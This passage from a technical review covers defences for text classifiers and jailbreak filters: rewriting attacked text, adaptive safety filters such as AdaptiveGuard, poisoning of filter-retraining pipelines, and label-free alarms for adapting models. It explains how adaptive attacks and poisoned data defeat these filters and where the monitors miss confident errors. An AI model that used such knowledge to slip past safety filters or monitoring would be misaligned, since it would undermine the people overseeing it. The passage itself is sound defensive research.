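| SST-2 | 92.4% | 92.0% | 4.8% | 24.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% |
| MR | 84.2% | 84.3% | 10.7% | 21.1% | 25.5% | 32.9% |
| MNLI | 83.5% | 83.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| AG News | 94.9% | 94.7% | 18.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 67.6% |

ATINTER lowers accuracy on unaltered texts by at most half a percentage point. It protects news stories well, probably because a story contains many words that reveal its topic. On short sentences about films, the TextFooler attack still succeeds three times out of four.

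The rewriter works to some extent with classifiers it was not trained for. The version trained for BERT on SST-2 raised the share of failed attacks on RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%, and on a BERT news classifier from 18.2% to 30.8%. On MNLI the result was only 1.1% to 2.8%. Larger rewriters did better. On SST-2, the average over the five attacks was 21.9% with 60 million weights and 45.9% with 3 billion. A prediction took 95 milliseconds with the standard rewriter, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

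The attacks seem to have run against the rewriter and classifier together, because they needed more attempts with ATINTER (137 per text on SST-2) than without it (95). That would make the test harder than one using fixed adversarial texts. But none of the five attacks was designed to defeat a rewriter. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could target the rewriter itself. They expect this to be difficult because the adversary never sees the rewriter's scores, but they did not test it.

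### Replacing the least expected words

Repair is also possible without training a rewriter. In *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023) repaired text with an unmodified BERT, which can guess a hidden word from the words around it. Despite the title, their method changes only the text, not the model's weights.

The method hides each word in turn and measures how unexpected the actual word is. Starting with the most unexpected word, it replaces each one with the first of BERT's 50 best guesses that is close enough in meaning to the word being replaced. It judges closeness with a separate table of synonyms, because BERT alone may offer "bad" where the text had "good". The method stops after three replacements. In one example, an attack had changed "manager" to "governance" and "win" to "getting" in a football story, and BERT classified it as world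 news. The repair restored "manager" and changed "getting" to "victory", and BERT classified the story as sport again.

McDermott and colleagues collected 1,000 successful attacks for each combination of two datasets and two attacks, TextFooler and an older one called PWWS.

| Dataset | TextFooler attacks reversed | PWWS attacks reversed | Correct answers kept on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
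| AG News | 79.0% | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 75.6% | 65.7% | 98.7% |

The accuracy lost on unaltered texts matters if attacks are rare. At the AG News rates for TextFooler, the method corrects more answers than it makes wrong only if successful attacks make up more than about 2% of the texts that the classifier would otherwise get right.

This static test favoured the method. The attacks targeted BERT without the repair step, and an attack program stops as soon as the answer changes, so many of the altered texts were only just misclassified. On AG News, the classifier's average loss was 1.28 on the TextFooler texts that the method repaired, which corresponds to a probability of about 28% for the correct class, and 2.24 on those it failed to repair. The repair rates are therefore best read as upper limits.

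### Later tests of repair

ATINTER and masked-word repair both date from 2023. *Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger language model, GPT-3.5, to repair attacked AG News stories. When the prompt asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 52.7%, which is less than half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The paper also reports 81.3%, but with a prompt that included the correct label, which no deployed system has. The test was also static, meaning that the attacks were not adapted to the repair step.

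A third method's results also depend heavily on how the attack runs. Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (*In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) replaced the words that most influenced the classifier, and BERT's accuracy after attack improved by 51.5% in one attack setup and 17.3% in another.

The tests against attackers who adapt to the defence come from neighbouring tasks. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that paraphrasing gave a document search system little protection, and none once the attacker anticipated it. A detector in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) let through 0.0% of attacks in a static test and 8.0% in an adaptive one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) retested 12 recent defences for language models against adaptive attackers with ample resources. The original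 evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks against most of the defences, but in the retest the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

None of these studies retested ATINTER or masked-word repair, but an operator has little reason to expect either to do much better against a persistent adversary. Repair is more useful against typos, copied tricks and people who give up after one attempt.

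### AdaptiveGuard: flagging unfamiliar prompts

A classifier can also learn from the attacks it receives. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety filter that screens the prompts people send to a chatbot. It is designed to handle new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. The filter is a small GPT-2 model trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in ordinary language. A second training objective used 17,176 jailbreaks to teach it to separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones.

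For each prompt $x$, the filter averages the signals in its second-to-last layer into one list of numbers, $f(x)$. It compares this list with the average list for safe training prompts, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$, and for unsafe ones, $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$, and keeps the smaller distance:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}, \qquad d_{\min}(x) = \min\bigl(d_{\text{safe}}(x),\, d_{\text{unsafe}}(x)\bigr)$$

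This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction, and a step adds more distance in directions where they vary little. Suppose the prompts vary independently along two axes, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A prompt 2 units from the average along the first axis has a distance of 1, and a prompt 2 units away along the second has a distance of 4.

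The filter flags a prompt as out-of-distribution if $d_{\min}$ exceeds a threshold, set so that 99% of the training prompts fall below it. Setting the threshold requires no new labels. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the filter caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5% of them.

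In the test, jailbreaks outnumbered ordinary prompts. If only 1% of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, about 96 jailbreaks and 342 ordinary prompts would be flagged at the same rates, so nearly four out of five flagged prompts would be ordinary.

### One update per flagged prompt

Each flagged prompt triggers one training step on a LoRA adapter, and the filter keeps the change. A step takes 0.6 seconds.

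Before any updates, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama Guard, an existing filter, caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts in three kinds of disguise. The paper shows AdaptiveGuard's starting rates only in charts. After training on about 50 examples of each type of jailbreak, one type after another, a single AdaptiveGuard model caught all 50 held-out examples of every type. It usually reached its best result on a new type after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

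These updates need labels. The test stream contained only known jailbreaks, so "unsafe" was always the correct label. In deployment, the filter also flags harmless prompts that look unusual. Someone has to separate these from the attacks, or the filter learns to block them. Yang and colleagues do not describe a source for these labels.

The test could not detect a filter that learned to block too much. One of the ten types was unsafe prompts in Zulu. A filter that blocked everything in Zulu would score 100% on that type, and the test had no harmless Zulu prompts to reveal the mistake.

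The F1 figures are also less reassuring than they look, because 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts are unsafe. If "unsafe" is the positive class, which the paper does not specify, a filter that blocked every prompt would have an F1 of 80.3%. When the researchers updated all of the filter's weights instead of an adapter, the filter caught every jailbreak, but its F1 was 80.0 to 80.1% for all ten types, almost the same as for blocking everything. The adapter's F1 of 85% is better, but a filter with that score could catch 80% of unsafe prompts and block 16% of safe ones, or catch 90% and block 43%. The paper does not report how many safe prompts the filter blocks.

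AdaptiveGuard is close to retraining. Each update is an ordinary supervised training step on a labelled example, and its effect lasts. It counts as test-time learning by Niu and colleagues' rule, but differs from a nightly training run mainly in its schedule and the number of weights it changes.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from researchers mostly at Anthropic, does retrain the classifier. It uses a language model to write many variants of each observed jailbreak, then fine-tunes a safety classifier on the variants and harmless queries. After one example of each of six kinds of attack, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for unseen variations. The researchers reset the classifier's threshold after training to hold its refusal rate steady, and it refused harmless queries only slightly more often.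 The labels came from a separate model that judged whether each attack had worked.

### Harmful content that looks ordinary

A filter that learns only from unusual prompts can't learn from harmful ones that look normal. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past a commercial filter from the security company Sangfor. Three were new ways of disguising a request, and three were kinds of harmful content the filter had never been trained on. AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged no examples of two of these kinds of content, misinformation about territorial claims and about physical dangers, so AdaptiveGuard never updated on them, and its F1 scores were 18.8% and 70.1%. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20 to 60% of the examples, but the researchers trained AdaptiveGuard on all of them, and its F1 scores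 were 86% to 94%.

Ming and colleagues compared AdaptiveGuard with their own system, SESG, which scored 96% to 99% on all six threats. SESG does retrain. When staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new disguise, these include harmless requests in the same disguise, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat the disguise itself as a threat, as it could with Zulu. SESG then trains a new filter from the original base model on the examples kept from every round so far.

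A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which its models wrote poor training examples.

### Steering a model through its inputs

An adversarial text can fool a frozen classifier, but it doesn't change how the classifier labels other people's texts. If the classifier learns from its inputs, anyone who sends it text also influences its later predictions for other users. Entropy minimisation is vulnerable to this because nothing outside the model checks what it learns.

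Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) showed in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* that an attacker who shares an adapting classifier with other users can make it mislabel chosen inputs while its overall pattern of predictions still looks normal. They tested only image classifiers. The size of the risk for text is uncertain because language models don't use batch normalisation, through which inputs in the same batch directly affect each other, but updates to shared weights would still carry over from one user to another.

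Retraining on labelled attacks has a similar weakness, this time shown on text. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who corrupted about 1% of the training data in a pipeline like that of Peng and colleagues could make the classifier block harmless prompts or miss harmful ones.

Operators can limit the damage by controlling what the model learns from and being able to undo updates. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step in SESG to make it harder to poison. Each round starts again from the base model, so staff can discard a bad round completely. SESG also releases a new filter only if its F1 reaches 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. AdaptiveGuard has no comparable check before an update takes effect, and each update builds on the last.

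Another option is to add a classifier for the new type of attack and leave the existing classifiers unchanged. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes a group of small classifiers with a router that chooses which of them to use. Adding a classifier trained on a new type of attack, and retraining the router to include it, raised F1 on that type from 0.70 to 0.92 when the router used a single classifier per prompt. If the new classifier performs badly, the operator can remove it and restore the old router.

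Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, keep all of the model's weights fixed and store what it learns as written rules. Their filter decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sharing a piece of personal information. When users report wrong decisions, a language model turns the reports into general rules, and the filter retrieves relevant ones for later decisions. A general rule applies only after enough evidence has accumulated. With $s$ cases that support the rule and $c$ that contradict it, its confidence is a low quantile of the distribution

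$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)$$

which describes how accurate the rule might be. With the 10% quantile, for example, one supporting case and no contradictions gives a confidence of 32%, and nine supporting cases give 79%. A rule based on a single report therefore has little influence, even though it has been right every time so far.

On three benchmarks, this raised the average F1 from 0.818 to 0.962. When Kim and colleagues reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, F1 was still 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the confidence requirement. Random errors are easier to withstand than deliberate ones because they rarely match. The researchers did not test a group of users filing matching false reports, which the method would count as supporting evidence.

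## Checking accuracy without labels while the classifier adapts

A filter that learns from flagged prompts or user reports gets some labels, but most deployed classifiers get none. Their operators have to use the incoming texts and the classifiers' outputs to judge whether an adaptation helps.

### Two forums with identical posts

Suppose the posts on a forum fall into three groups: 45% contain swearing, 25% mock beginners and 30% do neither. The current filter flags the swearing, and an adapted version flags the mockery instead. The forums below are invented, but the numbers come from Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*

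| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing posts that break the rules | 25% | 75% |
| Mocking posts that break the rules | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Other posts that break the rules | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Error rate of the current filter | 56.25% | 21% |
| Error rate of the adapted filter | 25% | 52.75% |

Both forums receive the same posts, and only the moderators' rules differ. A procedure that uses only the posts has to pick the same filter for both forums, so it will pick the worse filter for one of them. If the two forums are equally likely, it is wrong half the time and adds at least 15.6 points to the average error rate. A slight difference between the posts would help only a little. For example, if the evidence from the two forums overlapped by 80%, the procedure would still be wrong at least 40% of the time.

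A procedure can also fail because it uses too little of the evidence. Suppose a filter gives benign posts an average score of −1 and toxic posts an average of +1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and flags everything above 0. On a new forum the average score is 0.5. One explanation is that slang raises every post's score by 0.5, in which case moving the cut-off to 0.5 lowers the error rate from 18.8% to 15.9%. Another is that people write as before but 75% of posts are toxic. In that case, moving the cut-off to 0.5 raises the error rate from 15.9% to 24.8%, whereas the Bayes correction moves it to −0.55 and lowers the error rate to 12.7%. An operator who knew that one of these explanations was true could tell which from the full distribution of scores, but not from the average alone.

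Even when slang is the right explanation, an estimate of the shift from a small batch will contain errors. In this example, moving the cut-off helps only if the true shift is larger than about $\sqrt{2/n}$ for a batch of $n$ posts, which is 0.25 when $n = 32$.

The best adaptation method can also depend on the order of the inputs. Jhawar and Wang compared four adaptation methods and no adaptation on 36 pairs of image streams. The two streams in each pair had the same images in a different order. The best choice differed between the streams in 33 pairs, so a statistic that ignores order can't identify the best choice for both streams in those pairs.

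### The assumption behind each correction

Corrections that use only unlabelled texts avoid this limit by assuming that part of the relationship between texts and labels has stayed the same. Rewriting, paraphrase voting and entropy minimisation assume covariate shift, and entropy minimisation also assumes that the classifier is mostly right on the new texts. EM assumes label shift and well-calibrated probabilities. Batch calibration assumes the classes are about equally common. Supplying a new written policy or new labels requires no such assumption.

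Unlabelled texts can't confirm any of these assumptions. Covariate shift is also a weak assumption for texts unlike anything in the training data, because the classifier may never have learned their correct labels.

### When adaptation can recover

Niu and colleagues conclude from the theoretical work they reviewed that test-time adaptation has no universal guarantee. The results hold for particular objectives, update rules and kinds of stream, and most require that lowering the unlabelled objective also lowers the true loss. For example, in a simplified two-class model, a classifier that learns from its own predictions can approach the best predictor if the method derives its targets from the original training loss, but it can fail if the method treats the top-scoring class as certain.

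Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, express the requirement as a formula. Let $\nabla\psi$ be the gradient of the unlabelled objective, such as entropy, and $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the true loss. They assume that

$$\nabla\psi \cdot \nabla\ell \;\ge\; \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \zeta$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably a step that improves the unlabelled objective also improves the true loss, and $\zeta$ allows for a systematic mismatch between the two. After a shift, the number of batches that the model needs to recover to within $\varepsilon$ of its target loss grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, as

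$$\frac{C}{B\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is at least 1 and rises when neighbouring inputs resemble each other. Halving $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the recovery time, and doubling the batch halves it. If the dependence between posts shrinks to a quarter with each step along the stream, $C$ is 5, and 100 posts from one long argument may be worth as few as 20 independent ones.

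If $\zeta$ is too large, waiting longer doesn't help. The target is also modest, since it is the loss of the model close to the original weights that does best on the unlabelled objective, and that model may be less accurate than the classifier was before the shift.

On three sets of artificially damaged images, Zhou and colleagues measured a positive alignment $\alpha$, and Tent improved accuracy for all 15 kinds of damage. When neighbouring images were strongly related, the alignment turned negative and Tent collapsed. Measuring the alignment requires labels, so the theory is more useful to an operator for understanding a failure than for predicting one.

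### An alarm for a rising error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that goes off when an adapting model's average error rate has probably passed a set level. The operator needs a labelled sample of in-distribution inputs (1,000 in the main tests) and chooses a tolerated increase in the error rate (5 percentage points in the tests) and a limit on the chance of a false alarm (20%). The procedure has five steps.

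1. Measure the original model's error rate on the labelled sample and add a margin for sampling error. The result is an upper limit on the normal error rate.
2. Define the model's uncertainty as one minus its highest class probability. Find the cut-off that best separates wrong answers from right ones in the labelled sample, and record the share $F$ of the sample that is above the cut-off but correct.
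3. After each update, run the new model on the labelled sample and set the cut-off again. Tent lowers uncertainty on all inputs, so an old cut-off would soon flag almost nothing.
4. Average the share of new inputs above the cut-off over all batches so far, and subtract $F$. If the method's assumption holds, the true average error rate is at least this high.
5. Subtract a second margin for sampling error, and raise the alarm if the remainder is above the limit from step 1 plus the tolerance.

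The second margin comes from a confidence sequence, a kind of confidence interval that stays valid however often the operator checks it. The operator checks after every batch, so with an ordinary interval the chance of a false alarm would grow with each check.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of the labelled sample, and its cut-off flags 12% of the sample, including 5 percentage points that the classifier got right. On the new stream the cut-off flags 40%, so the estimated error rate is at least 35%. The formula in Schirmer and colleagues' paper gives a step 1 margin of 6 points for 1,000 examples. The alarm level is therefore 10 + 6 + 5 = 21%, and the alarm goes off unless the second margin is 14 points or more.

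The assumption is that, on the new stream, the share of answers that are uncertain but correct does not exceed $F$ plus the share of confident mistakes. This can fail if slang makes a filter uncertain about posts that it still classifies correctly. In the example, 25 of the 40 points might be correct answers. With no confident mistakes, the true error rate would then be 15%, and the alarm would be false.

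Confident mistakes make the assumption easier to meet, but they stay below the cut-off and don't trigger the alarm. An attack that leaves a classifier confident in wrong answers, as the altered comments in AdvCivil can, might therefore never set it off. The 20% limit applies only to false alarms, and the method has no limit on missed ones. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires a labelled test stream.

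All the data were images: photographs with and without added noise, yearbook portraits and satellite pictures. The main tests covered four adaptation methods, including Tent. Under severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches of 32 images for all four. It did not go off on photographs without added noise, or on satellite pictures where the error rate rose but remained below the alarm level. In a test with gradually increasing noise, a comparison alarm with access to every label went off first, and the alarm without labels went off soon after. With two other methods, which change only the model's last layer, the alarm failed under severe noise. Using an image's distance from the nearest class's typical features instead of the model's uncertainty gave tighter estimates of the error rate.

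The alarm also detected model collapse when the researchers caused it with a very high learning rate. This probably works because a collapsed model also gets most of the labelled sample wrong, so the new cut-off flags nearly everything. The alarm may miss collapse in a toxicity filter. A filter that labels every comment benign is right on 92% of Civil Comments, so collapsing to that answer would barely change the error rate. The operator would have to monitor missed toxic comments separately.

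The delay can be much longer than 25 batches because the method averages the error rate over the whole stream. If the error rate jumped from 10% to 50% after 900 batches, the average would take about 340 more batches to rise above 21%, even if the operator saw every label. Restarting the monitor shortens the delay, but each restart has its own chance of a false alarm.

Step 3 also takes a lot of compute, because running the model on 1,000 labelled examples after every batch of 32 adds about 31 predictions per new input. Schirmer and colleagues report that 100 examples worked almost as well, which is surprising because their formula would raise the first margin from 6 points to 19. The assumption also failed throughout the severe-noise stream for the one model that did not adapt, whose cut-off never changes. A frozen classifier behind a rewriter would have the same problem.

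### Conformal prediction under changed settings

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, with a guarantee that the set will contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the operator takes a labelled sample and records the probability that the classifier gave to each example's correct label. The cut-off is the value that 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed, with a small adjustment for sample size. For a new text, the method returns every label whose probability meets the cut-off.

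The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated classifier, provided the new texts come from the same source as the labelled ones and the classifier scores both in the same way. AnyJev's check on early stopping also requires the texts to come from the same source.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the texts and the trained model the same but varied the quantisation, the numerical precision of the stored weights (16, 8 or 4 bits), and the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores for each token. They tested eight models with up to about 7 billion weights on four datasets. Of the datasets, DBpedia-14 is the ordinary text-classification task, with encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 classes.

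The table shows how often the label set contained the correct answer when a model ran with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. "Other settings" means the researchers set the cut-off under one of the 11 other combinations of precision and temperature. Each figure is an average over the eight models, and the target is 90%.

| Dataset | Same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
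|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Changing the temperature can break the guarantee without changing any top answer. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1. The probabilities become 42%, 32% and 26% at a temperature of 2, and 66%, 24% and 11% at 0.5. A cut-off of 25% would return all three labels at a temperature of 2 but only one at 0.5. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who checked only accuracy would not notice the change.

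The DBpedia-14 averages combine models with very different coverage. With the cut-off taken from other settings, average coverage ranged from 79.5% for Qwen2.5-3B to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, which exceeded the promised level. With 4-bit weights kept and results averaged over deployment temperatures, the lowest coverage for a single model was 22%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that quantisation and temperature can each cause the failure alone. Their averages don't show this, because in every comparison the settings used for the cut-off varied in both quantisation and temperature. The two together clearly matter, and low temperatures were consistently the most sensitive.

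One remedy is to compute a cut-off under every setting and use the most permissive one. This restored coverage to about 90% or more but made the sets larger. On DBpedia-14, the average set grew from 1.6 labels to 2.0, and for Gemma 2 2B from 3.5 to 6.0. The remedy protects coverage only under settings the operator has tried. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, even the correctly matched method returned seven on average, so a set that meets its coverage target can still be of little use.

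An operator who controls the settings can recompute the cut-off on the same labelled sample whenever a setting changes. The customer of a hosted model may not hear about a change, but can rerun the sample at regular intervals. A classifier that updates its own weights changes its scores with every update, so its cut-off also needs recomputing. Even then, the guarantee would still fail if the incoming texts shifted.

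### Out-of-distribution scores that point the wrong way

Operators could also rank texts by how unusual they are, then rewrite or learn from the most unusual ones. AdaptiveGuard selects prompts by their Mahalanobis distance from the training prompts. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a similar distance with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. For each text, nine numbers summarise how the model's internal signals change from layer to layer. The text's score is the distance between these numbers and their average for 200 to 250 normal texts.

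Saghir measured the chance that a random text from an anomalous group, such as hateful tweets, ranks as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. With the groups matched for length, the distance scored 44.4% on hateful tweets, 46.7% on toxic Civil Comments and 43.5% on ironic tweets. Hateful tweets therefore tended to rank as less unusual than normal ones. The nine numbers still contained useful information, since a simple classifier trained on labelled examples scored 64.4% on the same hateful tweets and 61.4% on the ironic ones.

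The cause is the spread of the groups. For any group of texts, the average squared distance from the normal average is

$$\text{(distance of the group's centre)}^2 + \text{(spread around that centre)}$$

Suppose normal texts have a spread (average squared distance from their own centre) of 9, and hateful tweets have a spread of 6 around a centre 1 unit away. The tweets' average squared distance from the normal centre is then 7, which is less than the 9 for normal texts. Saghir tested this effect by rescaling the anomalous group until its spread matched that of normal texts. This raised the score for hateful tweets from 44.4% to 54.5%, but lowered the score for spam, which had a larger spread than normal texts, from 74.2% to 63.6%. The adjustment needs labels, so it can't be used as a correction in deployment.

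The distance does point in the right direction for spam. Of ten earlier evaluations, it did better than chance in five, and the other five were inconclusive. It therefore points in the wrong direction only on certain tasks, and its scores there are close enough to 50% that it is mostly uninformative. Saghir also ran the four main tasks on five language models, including Qwen3-0.6B. The score stayed on the same side of 50% in 19 of the 20 comparisons, so switching models is unlikely to help.

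Some scores perform well because they track text length. One, adapted from a method for checking generated answers, separated spam from ordinary messages 91.9% of the time, but only 53.0% of the time after Saghir matched the two groups for length. An operator who used it to choose texts for rewriting would mostly be choosing by length.

If the score were reversed, rewriting the most distant fifth of the posts would probably cover fewer hateful ones than rewriting a random fifth, and AdaptiveGuard would leave the new threats out of its updates. Its detector similarly missed two kinds of harmful content entirely in the test by Ming and colleagues.

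Even a score that runs in the right direction may not identify the texts that the classifier gets wrong. Saghir's groups differ in toxicity or irony, but not necessarily in whether the classifier labels them correctly. Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty in their alarm with the energy score, a popular measure of unfamiliarity. The alarm's estimates of the error rate became less tight for every adaptation method they compared, probably because an unfamiliar image is not necessarily misclassified. Entropy can fail too, as it did when it selected toxic comments for rewriting no better than chance. Before relying on a score, the operator can use a small labelled sample to check whether it ranks the classifier's mistakes above its correct answers.

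### Labelling a small sample

A hundred labelled posts would be enough to tell the two invented forums apart. The current filter's measured error rate would be about 56% on one and 21% on the other, with a margin of 10 points or less. Smaller differences take more labels. For a random sample of $n$ posts and a measured accuracy $a$, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If the classifier gets 80% of 100 labeled examples right, its true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88% (a margin of error of 7.8 points). With 400 labels, the range is 76% to 84% (3.9 points). Either sample would reveal a fall from 90% to 60%, but many of the gains from rewriting and voting are only one or two points, too small for either to detect reliably.

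An operator can compare two versions of a classifier with fewer labels by labeling only posts on which they disagree. The other posts don't affect the difference in accuracy, and finding the disagreements needs no labels. Suppose an adapted filter changes the answer on 10% of posts. The operator labels a random 100 of these, and the adapted version is right on 65. With two classes, the old version is right on the other 35, so the gain is $0.10 \times (0.65 - 0.35)$, or 3.0 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. A random sample of 400 posts would contain only about 40 disagreements, and its margin of error for the same gain would be 3.1 points, too wide to rule out zero gain.

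Rare classes are harder to check. If 8% of posts are toxic, a random sample of 400 contains about 32 toxic ones. A filter that catches 24 of them has a measured recall of 75%, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points. A sample of 100 would contain about eight toxic posts, which is too few to estimate recall well.
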